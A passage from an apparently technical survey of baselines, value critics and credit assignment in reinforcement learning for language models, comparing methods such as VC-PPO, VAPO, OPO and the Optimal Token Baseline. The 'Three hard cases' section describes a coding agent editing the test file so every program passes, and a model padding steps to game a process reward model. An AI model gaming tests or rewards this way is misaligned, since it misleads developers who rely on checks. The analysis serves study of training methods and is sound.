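They traced the collapse to two causes. The first was the common practice of initializing the critic from a reward model. Reward models learn to score complete responses and tend to give unfinished text low scores, so the predicted value rose along the response even when the chance of success did not. Each rise counted as positive credit, and these errors accumulated most at the earliest tokens. The second cause was training with $\lambda = 0.95$, which left the critic's targets at early tokens almost independent of the actual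 return.

VC-PPO first trains the critic on responses from a fixed policy. It then uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's credits. With the same base model, experimental setting and context of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9%. On science questions and programming, the two methods scored within a point of each other.

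With a shorter context of 8,000 tokens, Yuan and colleagues varied the policy's $\lambda$ and kept the critic's at 1.

| Method | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO, $\lambda = 0.9$ | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 29.4 |

At $\lambda = 1$, where the critic is only a baseline, VC-PPO did worse than GRPO. Its gains over GRPO came from replacing most of the observed return with the critic's predictions. Yuan and colleagues argue that any value function can replace returns in this way without adding bias, but their derivation eliminates only the prediction subtracted as a baseline. The predictions that replace later returns remain in the formula, so the claim holds only at $\lambda = 1$ or with an exact critic.

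Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, extended this work by adapting the policy's $\lambda$ to the response length $L$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

With the chosen $\alpha = 0.05$, $\lambda$ is 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. At the first token, the observed return has a weight of roughly $e^{-1/\alpha}$ regardless of response length. Here that is about two billionths, so the advantage estimates for early tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic.

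VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with published scores of 50 for DAPO and 47 for GRPO on the same base model. Removing the critic's pretraining lowered the score to 11, removing the separate $\lambda$ values lowered it to 33, and using a fixed $\lambda$ lowered it to 45. These results show how much a critic-based method depends on a well-trained critic. The 10-point lead over DAPO does not measure the critic's contribution, because VAPO also differs in other ways. For example, it adds a loss that imitates its own correct responses, and it scored 54 without that loss. VAPO still sampled 16 responses per prompt, so the critic did not reduce the amount of sampling.

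### Comparisons that hold more equal

Liang and colleagues compared several methods using the same training problems, batch size, policy learning rate and eight responses per prompt. They pretrained all critics for 50 steps. Their method, πPPO, shows the critic two siblings and their results, one success and one failure where possible. If all the siblings failed, it adds the correct answer. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

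| Method | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 46.2 | 49.3 |
| PPO | 43.5 | 47.9 |
| VAPO | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| πPPO | 50.3 | 51.6 |

Neither ordinary critic beat DAPO, and PPO did worse than GRPO at both sizes. Only the critic with access to sibling responses outperformed the critic-free methods, consistent with the CodeIO result.

Qi and colleagues found that an ordinary critic can also compete if its training is stable. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve sometimes, so a sound method should reach nearly full reward. With a modified PPO loss, training was stable at $\lambda = 1$ but not at $\lambda = 0.99$. One cause of the instability was that the critic could predict values outside the range from 0 to 1, although every return was 0 or 1. Restricting its output to that range stabilised training at $\lambda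 = 0.99$.

They also warn that explained variance can be misleading, because a critic whose targets contain its own earlier predictions can fit those targets almost perfectly while predicting actual returns poorly.

Their full recipe, BPCO, was then compared with Dr. GRPO using the same policy loss and the same number of responses per update. Dr. GRPO used 16 responses per prompt, while BPCO used one response per prompt and 16 times as many prompts. BPCO did better on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and about equally well on the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The comparison excludes the critic's computation. Including the reference answer in the critic's input helped on a set of 40,300 problems, but on the small set it made test accuracy peak and decline earlier.

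The number of responses per update may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, point out that larger batches average out noise but leave bias unchanged. They approximate the expected cosine similarity between an update and the true gradient as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}},$$

where $B$ is the number of responses, $c$ is the cosine similarity of the *average* update, and $\nu$ measures noise. Suppose a bootstrapped critic has $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$, and a group mean has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$. With 100 responses, the critic's update is better aligned, at 0.27 against 0.16. With 100,000, the group mean leads by 0.98 to 0.90.

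In training runs with the same policy loss and batch sizes, PPO's lead over GRPO disappeared as batches grew. On mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. On command-line tasks with contexts of up to 65,536 tokens, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

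These runs do not fully isolate the baseline's effect. The critics saw reference answers or hidden tests, GRPO divided its advantages by each group's standard deviation, and the command-line results come from one training run per setting. The computation figures include the critic. On the command-line tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO using 18% to 29% less computation.

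## How much variance a baseline can remove

Larger batches average out gradient noise from any source, but a baseline can remove only some of it. How much it can remove depends on where the noise comes from and how close the baseline is to the best possible one. Most methods try to estimate the value, which is often not the best possible baseline.

### The baseline with the lowest variance

Consider a choice with score $S$ and return $R$, where the choice may be a token, a step or a whole response. It contributes $(R-b)S$ to the gradient. The score has one entry per parameter, so the variance here is the sum of the variances of all the entries:

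$$\mathrm{Var}(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2 (R-b)^2\big] - \|\nabla_\theta J\|^2.$$

An admissible baseline does not affect the second term. The first is a quadratic function of $b$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2 R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2\big]}.$$

The constant baseline that minimizes variance, $b^*$, is the average return weighted by the squared norm of each choice's score $S$. Weaver and Tao (2001) and Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) established this result for reinforcement learning in general, and *OBLR-PO* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) derives the same formula for language models. Any other constant baseline $b$ adds $\mathbb{E}[\|S\|^2]\,(b-b^*)^2$ to the variance.

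Many people assume that the value is always the optimum. The two differ by

$$b^* - V = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\|S\|^2, R)}{\mathbb{E}[\|S\|^2]},$$

so they are equal only if the squared score and the return are uncorrelated. Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines*, give a similar condition and note that practitioners rarely use the optimum even though the formula is known.

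Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, and one parameter sets the log-odds of the first. The first action has probability 0.9 and a return of 1, and the second has a return of 0. Their scores are +0.1 and −0.9.

| Baseline | Contribution of the rewarded action | Contribution of the other action | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Value, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.0576 |
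| Optimum, 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The average contribution is 0.09 in every row, but using the value as the baseline makes the variance 64 times as large as using no baseline. The second action is rare, but its squared score is 81 times that of the first, so the optimal baseline is close to the second action's return of 0.

With two actions and one such parameter, the optimal baseline is the value computed with the two probabilities swapped, so it equals the value when both actions are equally likely. If the returns are 1 and 0, using the value as the baseline gives less variance than using no baseline only while the rewarded action has a probability below 2/3. However, in the setting that Mei and colleagues analysed, the value baseline kept the policy from committing too early even though the variance could grow without limit.

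### Length and energy as substitutes for the squared score

Computing the squared score of each response requires a separate backward pass, which takes too much computation for a large model. Two methods instead use quantities that are easier to obtain.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced OPO in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*. Its baseline is the group's average return, weighted by response length. They weight by length because they assume that the scores of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and that their sizes follow the same distribution, which makes a response's squared score proportional to its number of tokens. If half of the responses succeed with 500 tokens each and the other half fail with 1,500 tokens each, the baseline is 0.25 instead of the unweighted 0.5. Each success then gets a credit of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25.

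Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, use a different baseline at each position. They define the realised energy of a response as the sum of its squared token scores so far,

$$W_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \|s_j\|^2,$$

where $s_j$ is the score of the token at position $j$. The Optimal Token Baseline (OTB) at position $t$ is the average return when each response counts in proportion to $W_t$.

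To avoid backward passes, they replace each squared score with a proxy that needs only the probabilities the model has already computed:

$$\hat{w}_t = 1 - 2\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) + \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid h_t)^2.$$

This is the squared gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the logits, the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. It is close to 0 when the model draws a token it was almost certain of. In the two-action example, it is 0.02 for the likely action and 1.62 for the unlikely one. The ratio is again 81, so the proxy gives the exact optimum there.

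In a transformer, the proxy is proportional to the squared gradient of the last layer's weights, because normalisation keeps the input to that layer at a nearly constant length. Li and colleagues assume the same proportion holds for the rest of the network.

The OTB baseline depends on a token's position but not on the text. At token 300, all responses to a prompt get the same baseline, even if one is about to succeed and another has already gone wrong. In the running example, the value is 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B, but OTB subtracts the same number in both cases.

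### What the Optimal Token Baseline minimises

Li and colleagues call their baseline "the exact solution to the gradient variance minimization problem". It is the exact solution to a simpler problem, which is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_t\,(G_t - B_t)^2\big],$$

where $G_t$ is the return from position $t$ onwards and $B_t$ is the baseline. The variance of the full gradient also depends on products of scores at different positions, since the contributions of all tokens in a response add up. Li and colleagues remove these products in an appendix with two approximations.

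They first assume that the scores within a response point in similar directions, which lets them replace the products with the energy of the whole response. But in the same derivation they use the fact that scores average to zero at every prefix. This makes the average product of two scores from the same response exactly zero, so the scores cannot point in similar directions on average.

They then assume that the energy still to come is about the same for every response to a prompt. Under this assumption, their formula becomes a mixture of the energy-weighted mean return and the plain mean return. The weight on the energy-weighted mean is the share of the total energy the responses have used so far, so when they have used a tenth of it, the plain mean gets 90% of the weight. The algorithm, however, uses only the energy-weighted mean at every position.

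OTB may still be a useful weighting, but the derivation does not prove that it minimises the variance of the gradient.

### How a weighted group mean biases the gradient

OPO and OTB both estimate their baselines from the whole group, including the response that receives the credit. If response $i$ has a share $w_i$ of the total weight, its credit is

$$R_i - B = (1-w_i)\,(R_i - B_{-i}),$$

where $B_{-i}$ is the weighted mean of the other responses. With equal weights, every credit shrinks by the factor $(G-1)/G$, as in GRPO without normalisation. With unequal weights, the responses that count most in the baseline lose the most credit. In an OPO group with one response of 500 tokens and one of 1,500, the short response keeps three quarters of its credit and the long one keeps a quarter.

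Li and colleagues acknowledge that OTB has a bias proportional to $1/N$ for groups of $N$ responses, which they call negligible and compare to GRPO's bias. But GRPO's group mean only rescales the gradient by a constant, whereas OTB's bias depends on how confident the policy is. The following table gives the average update in the two-action example, where the true gradient is 0.09.

| Responses in the group | Plain group mean | Energy-weighted group mean |
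|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.068 | 0.026 |
| 32 | 0.087 | 0.084 |

With four responses, OTB keeps 29% of the expected update. If the two actions were equally likely, it would keep 75%, the same as the plain group mean. Because this fraction depends on the action probabilities, the bias is not equivalent to a change in the learning rate. Leaving the current response out of the weighted mean would remove the bias. The bias should be smaller for long responses than in this one-token example, because energy accumulates over many tokens and the weights become more even.

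The same effect may explain why Li and colleagues got worse results than OTB with a variant that weights each response by the energy of the current token alone. They take this as evidence that scores in the same response are correlated. But if one response has an unlikely token at a position where the others have likely ones, that response gets nearly all the weight. Its baseline is then almost its own return, so the token gets almost no credit.

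The documentation of verl, an open-source training library that includes the method, uses the same whole-group formula. According to verl's *Optimal Token Baseline (OTB)*, the baseline equals the return when there is only one response per prompt, so every credit is zero. Credit can also be zero at the end of the longest response in a group, because Li and colleagues average only over responses that still have a token at the current position. Once the others have ended, the longest response is compared only with itself.

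### Can four responses replace thirty-two?

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with 16 responses per prompt. The table shows each method's highest accuracy at any point in training. The method in the fourth row weights each response by its total energy, which gives one baseline for the whole response.

| Method | AIME 2025 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AMC23 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
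| GRPO | 25.3 | 31.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| RLOO | 24.4 | 29.0 | 74.5 | 90.6 |
| OPO | 27.3 | 35.3 | 84.5 | 93.3 |
| Total energy | 30.1 | 33.1 | 80.6 | 90.8 |
| OTB | 30.3 | 37.3 | 85.1 | 93.4 |

OTB had the highest score on all four benchmarks. It also did best in a second experiment, where a 7-billion-parameter model could run Python code over several turns. Most of the other methods collapsed within about 100 steps in that experiment. Reporting peak accuracy favours stable methods, because a longer run has more chances to reach a high score.

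The results do not settle whether energy is a better weight than length. Li and colleagues found that responses of equal length can have very different energies, and that training collapsed early when they used length in place of energy. But they compared length with their own proxy for energy, not with the true gradients. In the table, OPO also beats the total-energy method on three of the four benchmarks.

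The claim about sample efficiency comes from runs that used OTB with different group sizes. Four responses per prompt gave about the same accuracy as 32 and used 66% fewer tokens on ordinary mathematics problems and 68% fewer with Python. The runs compared accuracy, which need not track gradient noise. In a case like the running example, a better baseline could not make up for the smaller sample, because even with the exact value as the baseline, the average over four responses has eight times the variance of the average over 32. The larger groups may have contained more responses than training needed.

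OTB may also prevent collapse in ways unrelated to variance, because the mismatch between the sampling and training software lets the baseline affect the expected update.

The evidence for OPO is weaker. Hao and colleagues compared it with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt and fresh samples for every update. On AIME 2024, OPO scored 68.5% and GRPO 68.0%. On AIME 2025, OPO scored 50.0% and GRPO 50.2%. OPO had a clearer lead when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. By that measure, OPO scored 85.3% on AIME 2025 and GRPO 81.3%. However, GRPO divided its credits by the standard deviation of the group and OPO did not, so the length-weighted baseline was not the only difference between them.

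### Variance from states, actions and what follows

Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the variance of a policy gradient into three parts. If $g$ is the contribution of one action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[g \mid s]\big)}_{\text{states}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}_a(\mathbb{E}[g \mid s,a])\big]}_{\text{actions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[\mathrm{Var}(g \mid s,a)\big]}_{\text{what follows}}.$$

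The first part arises because a batch contains only some of the possible states, the second because the policy samples only one action in each state, and the third because only one continuation follows that action. A baseline computed exactly from the state or the action affects only the second part. Once the state and action are known, subtracting the baseline shifts the return by a constant, so the return's variance does not change.

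Tucker and colleagues used this decomposition to examine baselines that depend on the action itself. Such a baseline $\phi(s,a)$ would normally bias the gradient, so these methods add a correction:

$$\big(R - \phi(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\phi(s,a)\big].$$

If $\phi$ is the exact action value, this removes all the variance from actions. Several papers reported large improvements with learned versions of $\phi$.

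Tucker and colleagues measured the three parts of the variance on simulated robots, including a humanoid. With the observed return, most of the variance came from what followed the action, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would have reduced it little. Generalised advantage estimation reduced that part, and a perfect action-dependent baseline would then have helped. But learned baselines gave about the same variance whether or not they could use the action, and much higher variance than exact baselines.

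They then looked for the source of the reported gains in the published code of three methods.

- Q-Prop divided the first term of the formula by a standard deviation but did not divide the correction. When Tucker and colleagues scaled both terms, Q-Prop performed about as well as TRPO, the method it was meant to improve.
- A method based on Stein's identity appeared to reduce variance by up to six orders of magnitude, but its value function fitted the data poorly. Adding an ordinary state baseline reduced the variance by a comparable amount. The code also fitted the baseline to the current batch before using it, which lets a baseline absorb the returns it is supposed to judge.
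- The robot-control code for a third method, LAX, contained errors. After Tucker and colleagues corrected them, LAX did not outperform a state baseline.

Rescaling only part of the formula can change the gradient, as it does in Q-Prop. Suppose $\phi$ is wrongly 0.1 for A and correctly 0.2 for B in the running example. The correction term is then −0.025, and the first term averages +0.175, for a total of 0.15. Halving only the first term lowers the total to 0.0625. This kind of bias helped in Tucker and colleagues' experiments, where the original Q-Prop outperformed both the unbiased version and TRPO on the two robot tasks.

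Wu and colleagues had proposed a version that needs no correction. In many control tasks, an action has several components that the policy samples independently, such as the forces on different joints of a robot. The baseline for each component can then depend on all the other components, much as COMA's baseline depends on the actions of the other agents. Wu and colleagues reported faster learning on three walking robots and a simulated hand that opens a door. They also tested a task in which the policy must match a fixed list of numbers in a single step.

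| Components in the action | Iterations with a state baseline | Iterations with an action-dependent baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| 100 | 150 | 136 |
| 400 | 304 | 268.2 |
| 2,000 | 671.5 | 595.5 |

The code was not available when Tucker and colleagues wrote their paper, so they did not re-examine these results. Their decomposition still shows a limit on how much variance the method can remove on the walking tasks, since the method's baselines depend only on the state and the action. This limit does not apply to the number-matching task, where all the variance comes from the action because there is only one state and nothing follows the action. Even on that task, the improvement was at most about 12%.

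Tucker and colleagues concluded that a better value function would reduce variance more than adding the action to the baseline. They designed one that accounts for the time left in an episode, and it outperformed both state baselines and action-dependent ones. They still expect action-dependent baselines to help when a single action can decide the outcome, such as a step off a cliff.

### The first step of the running example

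In the running example, the policy chooses A or B with equal probability, and their scores are +0.5 and −0.5. The squared score is the same for both, so the optimal constant baseline is the value, 0.5. There is only one prompt, so no variance comes from states. The next table shows how much variance each response contributes to the gradient for the first step. It lists errors in the estimated baseline separately, since estimating the baseline adds noise.

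| Credit | From the choice | From the continuation | From errors in the baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.0625 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.1025 |
| Return minus leave-one-out mean, group of 4 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.061 |
| Return minus exact value | 0 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Difference of rollout averages, $K = 9$ | 0 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.011 |

The exact value removes all the variance that comes from the choice, because A and B then both contribute +0.15 on average. The remaining 0.04 comes from whether the model succeeds after A or B. No baseline that depends only on the prefix, or on the prefix and the choice, can remove it.

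Rollouts reduce this part by averaging over $K$ continuations. With $K$ independent rollouts both before and after the step, the variance is

$$0.5^2 \times \frac{0.25 + 0.16}{K} = \frac{0.1025}{K},$$

where 0.25 is the variance of a return from the prompt and 0.16 is its variance after either approach. This agrees with the rise in VinePPO's accuracy as $K$ increased. With $K = 1$, the variance is the same as with no baseline, which is a coincidence of the numbers in this example.

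Most steps affect the outcome much less than the choice between A and B does. If a step has no effect on success, its true gradient is zero and its contribution to the estimate is all noise. With returns of 0 and 1 and a success probability of $p$, the variance of that contribution is proportional to $p$ without a baseline and to $p(1-p)$ with the exact value as the baseline. The baseline removes a fraction $p$ of the variance, which is 90% when the model succeeds nine times in ten but only 10% when it succeeds one time in ten.

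A leave-one-out mean removes less variance because it is itself noisy. For a step with no effect, it lowers the variance only if $p$ is greater than $1/G$. With a group of eight and a prompt that the model solves one time in ten, the variance is about 3% higher than with no baseline.

How much the remaining noise matters depends on the batch size. Huang and colleagues derive the learning rate that minimises an upper bound on the remaining loss. It is proportional to

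$$\frac{n\rho}{1+n\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of responses in the update and $\rho$ is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance per response. For the first step, $\rho$ is 0.22 without a baseline and 0.56 with the exact value. With a single response, the better baseline doubles the best learning rate, from 0.18 to 0.36 of its maximum. With 64 responses, it raises it only from 0.93 to 0.97. The gradient of a real language model is much noisier relative to its length, so it takes far larger batches before the baseline stops mattering.

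### Rollouts or more responses?

The variance of 0.011 with rollouts is much lower than 0.04, but it requires 19 completions: the response itself, nine continuations from the prompt and nine from the end of the first step. The model could instead generate 19 responses and train on all of them.

| Use of 19 completions | Variance of the gradient for the first step |
|---|---|
| One response with nine rollouts at each prefix | 0.0114 |
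| 19 responses, no baseline | 0.0054 |
| 19 responses, leave-one-out mean | 0.0024 |
| 19 responses, exact value | 0.0021 |

The 19 responses give a more precise gradient even without a baseline, because each includes its own choice between A and B, and its outcome is evidence about that choice. Nine of the rollouts also start at the prompt and include this choice, but the rollout method uses only their average return and does not train on their choices. This fits the experiments by Singh and colleagues, in which rollouts did worse than GRPO when both used the same number of tokens.

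Late in a response, where continuations are shorter, rollouts can instead give lower variance than full responses for the same number of tokens. Suppose the model has written nine tenths of the response when it faces the same choice between A and B. The 18 continuations then use as many tokens as 1.8 full responses, so the total is 2.8 instead of 19. The variance with rollouts is still 0.0114. Using the same number of tokens for full responses gives a variance of 0.04/2.8, or 0.0143, even if every response reaches such a choice and the same parameter controls it each time.

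Late prefixes are also rare. If only one response in a thousand reaches a prefix, 18 more responses from the prompt have a 98% chance of missing it. Responses that miss it provide no direct evidence about the choice made there, so the credit for that choice still depends on a single return. With the exact value as the baseline, the noise from that visit has variance 0.04. Nine rollouts from just before the step and nine from just after it reduce the variance to 0.011.

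This advantage is smaller if the model applies what it learns at one prefix to similar ones, because noise from different prefixes then partly averages out. New responses also cover prefixes that the first response never reached. Rollouts near the end of a response remove little variance if success or failure is nearly settled by then.

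## What the credit does and does not mean

With enough samples, a good method estimates a step's advantage accurately, but that advantage can still differ sharply from the mark a teacher would give the step.

### Three hard cases

The table compares two kinds of credit for one step of a successful response. Group credit here is the return minus the exact value of the prompt, which is what a very large group would give. The value difference is the credit VinePPO estimates with rollouts.

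| Step | Value before | Value after | Group credit | Value difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake that the model always corrects later | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0 |
| A correct guess among four answers | 0.25 | 1 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| A step that games the grader | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

Suppose the model makes a sign error, always corrects it a few lines later, and succeeds as often as it would have without the error. Group credit gives the error +0.4 when the response succeeds and −0.6 when it fails, which averages to zero if the success probability is 0.6. Rollouts give it zero each time, apart from sampling noise. On average, neither method discourages the error, which is right for a reward that checks only the final answer. If responses had a length limit, the wasted tokens could lower the probability of success, and the error would then get negative credit.

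The correction also gets zero credit, although a human reader might call it the most important line of the response, because the continuations sampled after the error already contain it. Suppose instead that the error is rare and the model corrects it only half the time, failing otherwise. The error then gets −0.3 and the correction gets +0.3. If the model corrects the error nine times in ten, these credits shrink to −0.06 and +0.06.

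A model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option multiple-choice question guesses a letter. The right letter gets an advantage of +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. These advantages are exact, because the same letter would be right again. Training makes the model more likely to write the right letter after that prompt, so it memorises an answer without learning to solve the next question.

Value differences do help to judge the decision to guess. Suppose the model is equally likely to guess or work the problem out, and that guessing succeeds with probability 0.25 and working it out with probability 0.65. The value of the prompt is then 0.45. Deciding to guess lowers the value to 0.25, so that decision gets a credit of −0.2. If the model then guesses the correct letter, that step gets +0.75. Group credit gives both steps +0.55 in this case. Averaged over many guesses, group credit for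 the decision to guess is also −0.2.

A coding agent with a 30% chance of passing the tests edits the test file so that every program passes. Group credit gives +0.7 to the whole response, including any honest work in it. Value differences give +0.7 to the edit and roughly zero to everything else, so the more precise method concentrates the credit on the exploit.

No admissible baseline can prevent this, because an admissible baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged and this reward counts the exploit as a success. Developers have to change the reward or stop the agent from editing the tests. The problem also gets worse as training proceeds. When the agent cheats nine times in ten, the value before the choice is 0.93, so cheating gets a credit of only +0.07 and an honest attempt gets −0.63.

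If a process reward model scores each step and the algorithm adds up the scores, the language model can raise its total by writing safe steps that achieve nothing. Zhang describes PURE (2025), which addresses this by valuing a step by the lowest of the scores still to come instead of their sum. Exact value differences don't have this problem, because they always add up to the return minus the value of the prompt, however many steps the response contains.

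### Credit relative to the current policy

All three results follow from the definition of an advantage, which takes the current policy and the grader's verdict as given. Zhang makes the more general point that a different reference action, continuation policy or grader defines a different quantity, and that researchers call them all credit.

A credit of zero does not mean that a step is unnecessary. If a proof depends on one lemma and the model always states it correctly, the lemma gets zero credit, because the policy never does anything worse at that point. Most of the steps that Kazemnejad and colleagues examined had advantages near zero, but the solutions may still have needed them. Deleting a step and keeping the later text would not measure the step's importance either, because doing so repeats the fixed-suffix error.

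A mathematically sound step can also get negative credit. In the running example, B might be the standard textbook method and still get −0.3 because this model usually fails to carry it out.

The credit for a step can change as the model learns, even if the text of the step stays the same. When the policy chooses A nine times in ten, the value of the prompt rises to 0.74, and the credits become +0.06 for A and −0.54 for B. If the model instead kept choosing A and B equally often but learned to carry out B correctly with probability 0.95, the value would be 0.875 and A's credit would be −0.075. Step scores collected from one version of a model can therefore have the wrong sign for a later version.

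### Measuring progress under another policy

A weak policy provides little information about its own steps. If it fails from almost every prefix, almost every advantage is close to zero. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore measured a step's progress under a second policy $\mu$, which they call the prover. The credit of step $y$ at prefix $h$ is

$$Q^{\pi}(h, y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Adv}^{\mu}(h, y),$$

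where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the prover's advantage.

One possible prover makes $K$ attempts with the policy and keeps the best. If the policy succeeds with probability $q$ after a step, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. The table shows the difference between this prover's success probabilities after two different steps.

| Success probability after each step | Gap under the policy | Gap with 4 attempts | Gap with 32 attempts |
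|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| 0.08 and 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

More attempts make the difference between the steps easier to detect on the harder problem, but on the easier one a prover with 32 attempts succeeds after either step and hardly distinguishes them. Setlur and colleagues conclude that a good prover must separate the policy's steps clearly without ranking them too differently than the policy does, and that it doesn't have to be stronger than the policy.

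The prover's term generally biases the gradient. If the prover is the policy itself, the term only scales the expected gradient by $1+\alpha$. Suppose instead that a different prover in the running example succeeds with probability 0.4 after A and 1.0 after B. When $\alpha = 1$, its term contributes −0.15 to the gradient for the first choice, which cancels the true gradient of +0.15. With a larger $\alpha$, training makes the policy more likely to choose B, even though the policy fails four times in five after B.

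This bias arises because each step gets credit only for its own progress. An algorithm could instead credit each step with the sum of the prover's advantages for that step and all later ones. The intermediate values would then cancel, leaving the return minus the prover's value of the prefix, which is the return with an ordinary baseline. This would remove the bias, but the prover could then affect only the gradient's noise.

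In a toy task, Setlur and colleagues trained a small network to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens. With a suitable prover, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates and needed about a tenth of the samples required when training on the final reward alone. Much weaker or much stronger provers did not help.

They then trained two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on MATH problems, using a separate network to predict the prover's advantages. Accuracy rose by 11% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one. Compared with training on final outcomes alone, accuracy was more than 7% higher for both models, and they learned about six times as fast, measured in training iterations. That measure excludes the responses and continuations generated beforehand for the prediction network. The original 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both, even though the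 policies overtook it within a few updates.

A poorly chosen prover can lead a policy to learn useless steps. When steps were rewarded by a strong prover's action value instead of its advantage, the policies learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can succeed from almost any prefix, so even restating the question earned a high reward.

The most serious objection to the method is that it needs a prover suited to a policy that keeps changing, and Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find one. Zhang describes a later method, PRL (2026), which computes the advantage under the policy that would be optimal for an objective that also rewards randomness.

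Setlur and colleagues also argue that VinePPO should gain less than their method, because measuring progress under the policy itself gives the same gradient as the final reward. The expected gradient is the same, but VinePPO is meant to reduce the noise in estimating it. They support their argument with theory and a toy task with nearly exact advantages, and did not compare the two methods directly.

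### Baselines that look ahead

The lucky guess would succeed again, but some successes depend on events that the model cannot control or repeat. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a football match. Alice plays badly, but her new teammate Megan plays well and scores the winning goal. Alice did not know how good Megan was, so she expected an even chance of winning. Relative to that expectation, the win reinforces all of Alice's mistakes. A baseline that included Megan's skill would have predicted a win, and Alice's credit would have been close to zero.

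The credit is $R - V(h, \Phi)$, where $\Phi$ is information that becomes available only after the choice. As usual, $\Phi$ must be independent of the choice given the prefix, just as Megan's skill is independent of Alice's play.

For language models, the randomly chosen test suite mentioned earlier could play the same role. Suppose that in the running example the grader picks an easy or a hard suite with equal probability after the program is complete. A passes the easy suite every time and the hard one with probability 0.6. B passes the easy suite with probability 0.4 and never passes the hard one. The overall success probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2, but the value is now 0.7 with the easy suite and 0.3 with the hard one. A response that takes A and fails must have been graded on the hard suite, so its credit is −0.3 instead of −0.5.

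The average credits remain +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. The variance of the first step's gradient falls to 0.03, compared with 0.04 when the baseline is the prompt's exact value.

When $\Phi$ does depend on the choice, Mesnard and colleagues restore an unbiased gradient by weighting the baseline:

$$R - \frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{P(y \mid h, \Phi)}\,V(h, \Phi).$$

Choices that $\Phi$ makes more probable are over-represented in the average, and the weight cancels this exactly. The formula requires $\Phi$ to give nonzero probability to every choice the policy could have made. The weights may also become large, which can add noise.

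Mesnard and colleagues prove that the expected squared credit with an independent $\Phi$ is no larger than with the ordinary value. The variance of the gradient also depends on the squared scores, so this does not quite guarantee that the gradient's variance is no larger. Their experiments use environments designed to make credit assignment difficult, not language models.

The hard part is finding information that is independent of the choice. Developers can sometimes specify it by hand, as COMA does with the other agents' simultaneous actions. When they can't, Mesnard and colleagues suggest training a model that explains the outcome using the choice and a hidden random variable. After each episode, the algorithm infers one plausible value of that variable from the choice and the outcome, and passes it to the baseline. If the model is perfect, a single inferred value is independent of the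 choice, because averaging over all outcomes recovers the variable's original distribution.

An imperfect model can leak information about the choice into the baseline and bias the gradient. Leakage is especially likely in text, because every later token can depend on the current one. When a language model works alone and a fixed program checks its answer, only the random numbers used to sample later tokens are independent of the current token. Predicting their effect on the outcome could be about as hard as generating the response. The approach suits agents better, since they face outside events such as a server failure or an item going out of stock.

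### Judging actions once the outcome is known

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares how often the policy makes a choice with how often that choice appears in successful attempts. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, show how this relates to values when transitions are deterministic and the chance of success depends only on the current state:

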